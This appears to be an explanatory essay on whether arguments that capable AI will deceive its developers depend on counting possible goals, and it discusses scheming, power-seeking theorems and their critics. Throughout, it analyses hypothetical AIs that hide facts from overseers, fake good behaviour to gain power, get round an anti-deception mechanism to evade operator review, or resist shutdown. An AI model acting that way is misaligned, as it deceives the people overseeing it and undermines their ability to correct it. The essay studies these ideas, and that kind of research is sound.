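# Do arguments that capable AI will deceive depend on counting possible goals?

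## The argument from problem-solving and the charge against it

Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI predict that capable systems will deceive the people who build and use them. One argument for this prediction, the argument from problem-solving, relies only on the systems' ability. A system that is good at reaching its goals finds and takes the steps that help. Misleading people sometimes helps, so a capable enough system will mislead people when it does.

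Critics reply that the prediction depends on the misalignment premise as well as on ability. This premise is the claim that a trained system's goals will differ from what its developers intended, in ways that make deceiving them useful. A system whose goals match its developers' goals has little reason to deceive them. People who hold the premise often defend it by pointing out that most possible goals are bad. That looks like a counting argument, an inference from "there are more possibilities of this kind" to "this kind is likely", and critics have challenged such arguments about AI for some years.

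Suppose a company has trained an AI assistant to book its travel. An employee asks for the cheapest trip to a conference, and the assistant finds a discount code that takes a third off the fare but is meant for another firm's staff. The company would object to the assistant using it. A manager approves each booking after reading the assistant's short summary, and the assistant can mention the code or leave it out.

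### How training shapes a model

The assistant runs on a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input (a request and some search results) into an output (a booking and a summary). The parameters start out random. To train the model, developers run it on examples, score the outputs, calculate whether raising or lowering each parameter would have improved the score, and adjust all the parameters slightly in the better direction. They repeat this an enormous number of times. This method is called gradient descent, and its common form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of examples at each step.

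For chat assistants, the score first measures how well the model predicts the next piece of a text, and later reflects how people rate its answers. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether models will behave well in training for ulterior reasons, uses "reward" loosely for any such signal.

Developers choose the examples and the score, but they don't write a goal into the parameters. Gradient descent strengthens whatever in the model led to better-scoring outputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for their book, that gradient descent tends to adopt whichever mechanisms most easily improve behaviour, even if these build in drives that nobody intended. Suppose the company scored its assistant on the price of the trip and the manager's approval of the summary. If no improper discount turned up in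 training, the score could not distinguish an assistant that would refuse one from an assistant that would use it and keep quiet.

The training examples don't determine what the model does with new inputs, because many settings of the parameters give the same outputs on those examples and different outputs elsewhere. Which one developers get depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. In practice, developers often get the behaviour they want. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) points to chat assistants that learned to follow instructions from English examples and then followed them in other languages too. Defenders of counting arguments in the same discussion accept that neural networks generalise well to new data, but one of them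 still expects that, among the solutions training favours, those that generalise in unwanted ways vastly outweigh the rest.

### What it means for such a system to have a goal

The argument from problem-solving does not require an AI to feel desire. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) proposes a behavioural test, by which a system wants something if it keeps steering towards the same target whatever gets in the way. Borrowing an idea from Yudkowsky, he notes that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but that the description would begin to fit if the blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. The travel assistant passes this test to a modest degree. It tries another booking site when one is down, and it looks at flights the day before when the cheap one sells out.

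Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of Soares's essay that this sense of "want" is too weak to support the arguments people build on it. If an assistant pursues whatever its instructions name, users can control what it wants by changing the instructions. An assistant told to find the most comfortable trip, for example, stops looking for low fares. Arguments about AI risk concern goals that people cannot control or test for, and Christiano called the move from one sense of "want" to the other a "sleight of hand". The research group AI Impacts makes a related point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which says that the kind of goal-directedness favoured by economic pressure or training may not be the kind that would drive a system to seize control of everything.

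People also disagree about what a goal is inside the model. One view is that the model has a slot that holds the goal and an engine that pursues whatever the slot holds. Belrose and Pope reject this. They think a model learns many habits, each active in particular situations, which people may or may not find useful to summarize as a goal. Carlsmith, who takes the danger far more seriously than they do, also considers models whose motives are a tangle of heuristics and impulses with no separable slot.

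This matters less than it might seem for the discount code, because the company has a problem on either account if the assistant steers reliably towards low fares and treats the manager's likely objection as one more obstacle. The outcome depends on which target the assistant steers towards, and whether it keeps doing so in situations that the training examples left out.

A system is misaligned when the goals it pursues differ from those its developers intended. The company intended something like "the cheapest trip by means we would accept". An assistant with that goal gains nothing by hiding the code, because it doesn't want to use the code. An assistant that pursues the lowest price by any means gains from hiding it. So does one that pursues the manager's approval, if a full summary would lose it that approval. All three could have identical training records. Yudkowsky and Soares make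 the same point about present chatbots in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*: a model that wants to help and a model whose odder drives merely line up with helping act alike in typical cases, so telling them apart requires looking at unusual cases.

Some differences between a system's goals and the intended ones are harmless, though. An assistant might prefer morning flights when two flights cost the same. The company never intended this preference but would not mind it, so the assistant would have no reason to hide it. Imperfect training is therefore not enough for the misalignment premise, which requires the system's goals to differ in a way that sets it against its developers.

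### Two families of argument

One family of arguments concerns whether training is likely to select schemers, which are models that behave well in training in order to gain power later for a different goal. A scheming travel assistant, for example, would make faultless bookings for a year to gain access to the company's accounts, which it wants for some unrelated purpose. Carlsmith's basic reason for concern is that, if good behaviour in training is a good route to power, a very wide variety of goals would motivate a model to scheme, while models that score well without scheming need fairly specific goals. A related argument is that, because so many goals would lead to scheming, training can give a schemer a very simple one. Carlsmith weighed these arguments against other considerations, including the extra reasoning that scheming requires. He estimated the probability of scheming at about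 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its own situation and was trained with the standard methods of the time. Belrose and Pope, who reject the inference that schemers are more likely because more goals lead to scheming, put the chance that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

The argument from problem-solving, which Soares set out at length in 2023, is of a different kind. It concerns what a capable system does with whatever goals it has. The company wants an assistant that compares options, works around obstacles and foresees how a manager will react to a summary. Those skills are enough to discover that leaving out the discount code keeps the fare low. The company can penalise every lie it catches, but the omission will still be useful, because its usefulness depends on the manager and the fare. The company also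 cannot train away the general skill of noticing useful facts without ruining the assistant. None of this requires a plan made far in advance or an attempt to gain power. Carlsmith himself notes that models which are not schemers may still have goals that give them reasons to deceive.

This second argument looks as though it could survive the failure of the first, because it doesn't require comparing the number of schemers with the number of honest models, or supposing that training picks between them at random. It relies instead on capability, which AI companies are deliberately increasing. Belrose and Pope hold that almost all arguments for taking scheming seriously depend on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing is known to favour any of them. A defender of the argument from problem-solving could concede everything they say about that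 principle and still cite the example of the code that lowers the fare.

### The charge

According to the charge, this independence is only apparent, because the prediction has two premises:

1. A capable system deceives its developers when deceiving them serves its goals.
2. A trained system's goals will be such that deceiving its developers serves them.

The points about problem-solving all support the first premise. The second, the misalignment premise, needs its own defence. An extremely able assistant that wants the cheapest trip the company would accept satisfies the first premise, but it never hides a discount code because doing so never serves its goal.

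Soares draws much the same line in his essay on wanting. He first ties success at long tasks to wanting, then makes a second claim, "supported here by even less argument", that a system which learned to pursue some target need not want that target in particular. He gives the example of human evolution. Early humans behaved as if they wanted to spread their genes, but they actually wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and their descendants invented birth control.

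A related page, If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains why a mind's ability doesn't determine its goals. Capable minds with the same information come to agree in their predictions because there is one reality to check predictions against, but nothing similar makes their goals converge. If that is right, the company can't infer from its assistant's cleverness alone that the assistant is trustworthy or that it wants the wrong thing.

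The rest of the charge concerns how people then fill the gap. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one defender grants that any such argument needs a measure, a rule for how much weight each set of possibilities gets. The defender maintains that on every reasonable measure, AI ends up caring about things other than human values, so "most goals are misaligned". *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post critical of this style of reasoning, describes a version about human survival. On this version, only a tiny fraction of the vast space of possible goals is compatible with human survival, so one should expect an AI's goals to fall outside that fraction unless there is good reason to think that training selects for it.

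The narrow-target claim is that acceptable goals are a very small part of all possible goals, so imprecise training will miss them. Carlsmith describes the argument from the number of schemers as in a sense an extension of this claim. He also sees the gap in its naive form, since most arrangements of car parts are not a car, yet factories build cars. If the misalignment premise has no better support than this claim, the objections to counting schemers also apply to the argument from problem-solving.

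The charge combines three questions that could have different answers. The first is whether the argument needs the misalignment premise. It may not, because an assistant with exactly the intended goal might still conceal the code, for example if the company wants both low fares and clean bookings but has never settled which comes first. If deception can arise even when the system's goals match the intended ones, the charge fails whether or not the misalignment premise depends on counting possible goals.

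If the argument does need the premise, the usual support for it may not be a count. "Of all the goals the assistant might have picked up, few are the company's" is a count. "The company scored the price and the summary and never checked where the discounts came from" is a claim about one training process, which can be assessed without surveying the possible goals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer both kinds of support. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, gives what sounds like a count. It explains unintended goals by the many ways there are to perform well in training, so an AI that learned to paint a barn red might have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Elsewhere on the site, they illustrate a mechanism with a story about squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct because evolution could find that instinct far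 more easily than it could produce a squirrel with a plan for passing on its genes.

The premise may be true even if counting possible goals is a poor defence of it, and other evidence might support it. If the company found in its records that managers had regularly given higher marks to summaries that left out awkward details, it would have a reason to suspect its assistant, however many of the possible goals are acceptable. But that reason would apply only to one assistant and one way of scoring it, whereas the argument from problem-solving makes a prediction about capable systems in general.

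## Where the misalignment premise enters

Soares set out the argument from problem-solving most fully in his March 2023 essay *Deep Deceptiveness*. He wrote it after conversations with researchers at large AI companies who seemed to him to suggest that developers could simply train AI not to deceive. He thinks such training would remove crude deception but not its cause, which is that deceiving helps.

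### The argument in four premises

The essay is informal, but its reasoning fits into four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system has objectives.
2. It searches in a general way for whatever serves them, and it can combine methods that it learned on unrelated tasks.
3. Deceiving its overseers would serve its objectives.
4. Nothing reliably stops it from finding that fact and using it.

Therefore the system will deceive its overseers.

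Soares illustrates this with a story that he calls fanciful and too specific to be likely. An AI is designing an artificial bacterium and sends instructions for experiments to a human-run laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deceptive outputs, and it has ended up with an internal mechanism that shuts down deceptive thoughts as they begin. The AI notices that unusually long instructions lead to long delays, and it extrapolates to a small chance that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years. The delays actually occur because human operators read long instructions before deciding whether to discard them. The AI can't consider this explanation, because thoughts about operator review set off the mechanism.

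The AI gets around the obstacle with an ordinary technique. When a line of thought keeps stalling, it restates the problem in an abstract format it has used for strategy games, a network of points and weighted links. The operators become points, and their tendency to check carefully becomes a weight. The AI then searches the network and finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long request after a dozen or so small ones. The mechanism against deception has never worked on abstract networks, and extending it to them might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games.

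Nearly all the detail in the story supports the premises about general search and the lack of a reliable barrier. Restating a problem is a useful habit, no single step is deceptive, and developers who trained the habit away would cripple the system. Soares expects real AIs to have some other weakness rather than this exact one, because any set of mental tools rich enough for hard problems can combine in ways nobody foresaw. One can doubt that, but it isn't an argument about how many goals are bad.

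The premise that deception would serve the AI's objectives gets much less support. Soares writes in his summary that this is a fact about the world rather than about the AI, but he adds in a parenthesis, "barring some great alignment feat". The misalignment premise enters the argument in that parenthesis. An alignment feat would mean giving the system goals that deception does not serve, so deception would serve the AI's objectives only if the developers have not managed this. The word "great" implies that failure is normal.

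Whether deception helps an AI depends on its goal as well as on the world. Every travel assistant faces the same manager, fare and discount code, but only an assistant willing to use the code gains by hiding it. When Soares calls the usefulness of deception a fact about the world, he emphasizes the part that developers cannot change through training, rather than the goal, which they are trying to shape.

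Soares knows this, and near the end of the essay he describes two ways to solve the problem. Developers could make it false that deception benefits the AI, by building one that can wonder "with all its might" whether to deceive its operators and find that the answer is no. Or they could ensure that the AI never puts its thoughts together in a way that reveals and exploits the benefits of deception. He thinks the optimists are attempting the second, and he argues that it would require a far deeper understanding of the AI's mind than they suppose. The essay can reply to people who hope to suppress deception in a system whose goals may conflict with theirs without proving that the goals will conflict, but it would need to prove this to support a general prediction that capable systems will deceive.

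Readers who discussed the essay online also disagreed about which goals training can produce. One observed that the AI in the story applies its full intelligence to the experiments, while its honesty is little more than a reflex. If it had an equally strong and settled desire to be open with its operators, it would apply its intelligence to that too, for instance by looking for ways its plans might mislead them. This reader did not know whether rewards and penalties would produce such a desire, because penalising an AI for deceiving looks, by default, identical to penalising it for getting caught. Another thought they almost certainly would not, partly because an AI has to be quite capable and coherent before it can hold such a desire stably, and an AI like that is already dangerous. Neither reader questioned the AI's ability to search.

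In a separate online exchange about whether researchers can measure how hard a deceptive system is to detect, one participant reduced the argument to three conditions. Deception arises if the AI has some goal, deceiving humans is a good strategy for that goal in its environment, and no limit in the AI prevents it from finding and carrying out the strategy. Such limits might be an architecture that cannot express the strategy, an inductive bias that makes it very improbable, or constraints from training. The other participant agreed and pointed to Soares's essay for the details.

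This conditional is hard to fault, and it is simpler than the four premises because it merges general search with the absence of barriers. But it mentions only "some goal", as if any goal would do, and it treats the usefulness of deception as a property of the environment. If the goal changes, deception may no longer be a good strategy, even in the same environment. The participants then listed what matters in practice, including the power of the system, the strength of the environment's incentive to deceive, and the number of ways the system can act on its surroundings. They did not include the chance that the system has the wrong goal.

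An example from the same exchange has a similar gap. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. He paused the simulation after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that recognised the test environment and stopped replicating there. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they began speeding up at random, so some escaped deletion. The participant who told the story did not think it strong evidence about realistic AI systems, but it does illustrate how selection can get round a barrier. However, the simulation favoured fast replication from the start, while Ofria wanted slow replication, so the example can't show how often AI training creates such a conflict.

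Soares's wording allows a weaker version of the premise. He often writes of the AI's "local objectives", and avoiding delays at the laboratory is one, a step towards the bacterium that the developers asked for. Perhaps an AI could have exactly the intended final goal and still deceive in pursuit of such a step. Suppose the travel assistant has the same final goal as the company but gives one part of itself the narrower task of getting bookings approved quickly. That part might discover that managers approve anything on a Friday afternoon. If the assistant compared this trick with its full goal, it would reject it, because the company wants its managers to check bookings. It would use the trick only if the narrower task left out that requirement. This version of the argument therefore doesn't require a misaligned final goal, but it still requires a mismatch between what the developers intended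 and the objectives that steer the system's behaviour from moment to moment.

### How much the prediction depends on the premise

A small calculation shows how much is at stake. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Let M mean that a system's goals differ from the intended ones in a way that makes deceiving its developers useful, and let D mean that the system deceives them. Then:

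P(D) = P(D given M) × P(M) + P(D given not M) × (1 − P(M))

Suppose a capable system has a 90 per cent chance of deceiving if its goals are misaligned in this sense, and a 2 per cent chance if they are not. If misalignment is 99 per cent likely, the overall probability of deception is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01, or about 89 per cent. If misalignment is 30 per cent likely, it is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7, or about 28 per cent.

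Soares's laboratory story bears on the 90 per cent figure. A reader who finds it convincing enough to raise that figure to 99, but still thinks misalignment is 30 per cent likely, would raise her estimate of deception only from 28 to 31 per cent. If she instead kept the 90 and raised the chance of misalignment from 30 to 40 per cent, her estimate would rise to 37. With the other figures at their original values, deception becomes more likely than not once the chance of misalignment passes about 55 per cent.

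Most people would still be alarmed by a 28 per cent chance that a powerful system deceives the people in charge of it, so a critic who lowers the estimate this far hasn't removed the reason to worry. But she has a good reply to anyone who calls deception the default outcome. The calculation also depends on defining M narrowly. If M included the assistant that prefers morning flights when prices are equal, the probability of M would be close to 1, but the 90 per cent would no longer be believable, because a harmless preference gives an assistant nothing to hide.

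### Three strengths of the premise

People state the misalignment premise in at least three ways. Some say that almost all possible goals are misaligned. Others say that a particular training process will probably produce a misaligned goal. Still others make the weaker claim that a system's goal will diverge from the intended one in some situation where deception is advantageous. These claims are easy to confuse, but they support different conclusions.

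The claim that "almost all possible goals are misaligned" describes a collection of goals, not an AI system or a training method. It supports the conclusion that developers who picked a goal at random from the collection would almost certainly get a bad one. Applying the claim to the travel assistant requires an account of how training selects from the collection. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, but thinks it fair to doubt this. Even if an intelligent system could in principle want anything, a system that developers train for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to have any other particular desire.

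A claim about what a particular training process will probably yield can supply a value for P(M), and people can argue about it by examining the data, the scores and the results. Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, for example, defend such a claim by arguing that many goals would fit the same training. How much such a claim proves depends on how badly misaligned the goal has to be. Thorstad (2026) presses defenders of AI risk arguments on this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He would not be surprised if AI agents turned out to be misaligned to some degree, since a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would qualify. An argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity requires much more severe misalignment, in which the system either sees far too little wrong with disempowering people or values some other goal so strongly that it outweighs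 the harm.

Thorstad reviews the usual evidence for misalignment and finds nothing on that scale. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean much better. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

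That exchange is weak evidence about the model's goals. It shows that the model can work out what people would object to, but the assistant that hides the discount code needs the same ability. An assistant could give the right answer in conversation because it shares the company's values or because it has learned what the company likes to hear. Thorstad's point about degree is stronger, but how strong depends on whether the argument is meant to predict deception or catastrophe. An assistant that overvalues low fares only slightly may still leave a line out of a summary. The claim that training will produce some misalignment of this kind can therefore support a prediction of deception, though it falls far short of supporting a prediction of catastrophe.

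A system's goal can be right almost everywhere and still diverge in some situation where deception helps. Suppose, again for illustration, that the assistant's goal conflicts with the company's in one booking out of every thousand, and that concealment helps in those bookings. Over ten thousand bookings, the assistant will face about ten such cases and is almost certain to face at least one. If it searches well and nothing stops it, it will deceive somebody. This is enough to make the statement "capable systems will deceive their developers" literally true, and it fits Soares's warning that the next clever combination of ideas may always be the one that reveals the advantage of deceiving. It does not show that deception will be frequent, or that it will matter much, since the ten cases might all involve discount codes.

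### A different claim about most goals

Arguments about AI risk also include the claim that most goals make power useful, and make deception useful wherever overseers could keep a system from gaining power. This is easy to confuse with the separate claim that most goals are misaligned. It is known as instrumental convergence, the idea that many different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed self-preservation, preserving one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources among these steps. The travel assistant, for example, can do little to achieve any goal after the company has switched it off. If the company would switch it off on learning about the discount code, the assistant has a reason to keep the code secret.

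"Most goals are misaligned" is a claim about whether developers would approve of the goals, while "most goals make power useful", or instrumental convergence, is a claim about what would help to achieve them. Even an assistant that wants exactly what the company wants gets more done if it stays switched on, so instrumental convergence can't show that a system has the wrong goal. It instead explains how a small difference in goals could lead to conflict. If nearly every goal makes power useful, even a mild, seemingly harmless preference for morning flights gives an assistant some reason to want control over the timetable.

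*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) gave the best-known mathematical version of the idea. The paper uses a simple kind of model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and rules for where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents a goal. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

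Suppose a system can let its operators shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and reach any one of nine others. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank the ten outcomes from best to worst. Each outcome comes first in a tenth of those rankings, so shutdown is best in 362,880 of them. In the other 90 per cent, a system that reliably reaches its best outcome will stay on, even if it has no desire to survive.

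The general theorems replace this count with a comparison of permutations, which are the different ways of assigning a reward function's values to the states. Suppose that the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, meaning that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. If certain further conditions hold, then for any reward function, at least as many permutations favour the action with more options as favour the other. The proof works by pairing permutations. Swapping the matching states turns each permutation that makes the smaller set better into one that makes the larger set better.

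Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the greatest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the factor in front stops power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose which of two other states to move to and remain in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

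A corollary shows that, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid any given state in which the agent would remain for ever. Shutdown is often such a state in these models. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, in which dying leads to a single final screen and staying alive leads to thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them do not resemble the game's real score.

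These results are mathematically sound claims about most permutations, with every permutation weighted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be likelier to specify some permutations than others. In their discussion, they write that with no prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions, but that people do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Anyone who predicts a real system's behavior directly from the theorem is therefore making a counting argument that relies on the principle of indifference. Turner has since rejected counting arguments about AI.

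The theorems also apply only to optimal policies in finite models. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to decision-makers that need not be optimal, provided that changing their settings can redirect their choices from one set of outcomes to another. The extended result is closer to describing trained systems, but it is still about most settings and does not show which setting a training process will reach.

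The nine-to-one example reveals another weakness. Shutdown comes first in only 10 per cent of the orders, but so does each of the other nine outcomes. Shutdown seems rarely preferred because the model counts it as one outcome and compares it with a group of nine. Thorstad illustrates this with a thought experiment in which he replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 81 states and there are still nine outcomes elsewhere, the best outcome lies in Dreamland in 90 per cent of the orders. By the reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown, most agents would enter Dreamland and do only harmless things.

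A defender can accept this conclusion, but then developers have an easy remedy, since they can offer their systems a Dreamland. Or the defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but he points out that it abandons the way of counting that the prediction about shutdown relied on. The reply seems right, but it creates a problem for the defender, because whether 81 dreams count as 81 outcomes or one then depends on what the agent cares about, and the theorem was supposed to let people ignore that.

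### From what would help to what a system will do

Even if power would help with nearly every goal, it doesn't follow that a system will pursue it. Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because, even ignoring the risk of failure, he values the wealth less than the time it would take. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that pursuing some power is very different from pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about states, which want power but don't destroy every competitor.

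Soares's argument can have the same gap. "Deceiving its overseers would serve its objectives" might mean that deception would help with one of the system's objectives, or that deception is the best option given all of them. The weaker reading is easy to believe, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If an assistant wants low fares and also wants its manager to be well informed, hiding the code helps with the first objective but harms the second. The conclusion does follow from the stronger reading, but defending that reading requires showing that the system has no other objective important enough to make telling the manager the better option.

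Gallow also tests how much instrumental rationality alone implies. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks which choices she is more likely to make than if she chose at random. He has to ask about probabilities because, for any two acts that differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the milk. Gallow finds that random desires bias Sia towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

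The bias towards later choices resembles what Turner and colleagues call power-seeking. Gallow denies that it is power in any ordinary sense, though the two may overlap in particular decisions. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. This challenges goal preservation, the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's analysis supported.

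Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about. His random agent maximises expected utility, and its goals meet three conditions: swapping the values of two outcomes never makes a goal more or less likely, no region of possible goals has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. If one option allows everything another does and more, this agent is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney thinks survival typically comes close to the second case, because a surviving agent can usually still do nothing, with the same results as if it were gone.

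Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the results don't cover such choices. Take ten outcomes again. One option lets the agent rule out a single outcome and face equal chances of the other nine. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 3 in 12, with each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first option, which guarantees it a good result, while the second gives it an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Which option offers more power depends on the kind of goal, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can avoid this problem while still predicting what random agents will choose.

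The prediction regains much of its strength when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or already expected to do very well without it. In a world where many agents check one another, Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be of relatively little use in predicting how an AI will behave. The travel assistant is in such a world. It has a narrow job and a manager above it, and hiding a discount code would not bring it close to absolute power.

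An agent can also have power in this sense without being in conflict with anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would go along with anyone's suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings, and none has any reason to deceive the rest. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. If a system's developers are happy for it to have the resources it needs, it can ask for them. Its reason to want resources therefore becomes a reason to deceive only if the developers would object to how it gets them or what it does with them.

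This leaves the question of why anyone should treat a real system's goals as random. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do under a permutation of those values is irrelevant. A defender might reply that an agent with good values was lucky, because it could easily have had one of the many bad permutations. Thorstad answers that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think a slightly different upbringing would have reversed that preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her multiplies the permutations that favour crime, but hardly raises the chance that he would have become a criminal.

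The comparison exposes the missing step, though it doesn't show that AI training works like a human upbringing. Thorstad assumes that a superintelligent system would have enough capacity for moral learning, and good enough training data, to conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. That is a claim about what training produces, and anyone who accepts the misalignment premise will reject it. Tarsney, who defends a version of instrumental convergence, says he has given no argument for regarding the goals of real AI agents as anything close to random. Those agents might be averse to seeking power, or their values might be close enough to human values that their power would do no harm. Predicting deception from his theorems still requires a value for P(M).

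## What a counting argument is and why critics reject it

Predicting deception from a system's problem-solving ability requires a value for P(M), the chance that the system's goals make deceiving its developers useful. A counting argument estimates P(M) by comparing the number of good and bad possibilities. Critics have most closely examined Carlsmith's version, which concerns scheming rather than misalignment in general.

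### The formula

Let T be the set of possible systems that would do well in a given training process. Let A be the systems in T whose goals give them no reason to deceive their developers. If training ends with a system in T, then:

P(A given T) = m(A) / m(T)

Here m is the measure that training induces, which gives each set of possible systems the probability that training produces a system in that set. Nobody disputes the formula, since it is only the definition of a conditional probability. For a system that has done well in training, P(M) is 1 minus this fraction.

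The dispute is about m, which nobody knows for a large model. A counting argument replaces m with a plain count, so the chance of an aligned system becomes the number of systems in A divided by the number in T.

Suppose that a thousand possible goals would give the travel assistant a good training record, and that the company could accept ten of them. Counting each goal equally gives a 1 per cent chance of an acceptable one. But the chance changes if training favours some goals over others, even though the number of goals stays the same. If training is 200 times as likely to produce any one of the ten as any one of the other 990, the ten have a combined weight of 2,000 against 990, and the chance is about 67 per cent. If training is instead 200 times less likely to produce each acceptable goal, the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000.

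Goals are also hard to count literally. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems infinite, and he uses "count" loosely to refer to a measure. A real computer can represent only finitely many settings of a model's parameters, so one could in principle count those, but many different settings may give a model the same goal.

### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

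Carlsmith imagines a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins within an episode, the stretch of activity they score. A model might score well because it wants the coins, something that nearly always comes with coins, or the reward itself. These motives are fairly specific, but a schemer, which collects coins during training so that it can pursue its real goal later, could have almost any goal, such as maximizing paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time. If scheming works as a strategy, then in this sense there are more schemers that score well than non-schemers.

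The strict counting argument goes directly from this comparison to the conclusion that, absent further argument, training probably selects a schemer. Carlsmith explains the argument but says he does not yet see how to make sense of the inference. The inference would work if training were equally likely to produce each model in T. But schemers differ from other models in ways that could affect training, such as the extra reasoning they must do. A bias against schemers as a class could matter far more than their number.

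Carlsmith illustrates this with an invented ratio. Suppose there are 2^100 (about 10^30) schemer-like goals for every goal of another kind, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps of selection against schemers would then cancel their numerical advantage, and as Carlsmith understands it, training a very large model may take more than a million steps. The example assumes that something in the training works against schemers. If schemers and other models get identical scores, and the training method has no bias between them, a million steps will not change the ratio.

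Carlsmith relies mainly on what he calls the hazy counting argument, which he describes as unprincipled and informal. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training would avoid schemers. The argument does not produce a figure, and the number of goals only makes scheming a more robust hypothesis than one that depends on a single odd motive. For example, a model could game its training because it wanted the staff who built it to get pay rises, but Carlsmith would not take that possibility seriously just because nobody had ruled it out. He also worries that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because the people around him discuss it so much.

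Carlsmith, in *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, traces a fairly large share of the reasons for expecting schemers back to some form of counting, so the case for expecting them depends in large part on whether counting arguments work.

### The parallel with overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024) starts with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. A network overfits when it matches its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network that does well on new examples has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on them. More networks therefore overfit than do well, so by this argument we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

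People once believed something close to this. Belrose and Pope cite a popular 2006 textbook, which points out that infinitely many curves pass exactly through a given set of points and that almost all of them predict further points terribly. Many researchers expected networks with more parameters than training examples to fail on new data in the same way.

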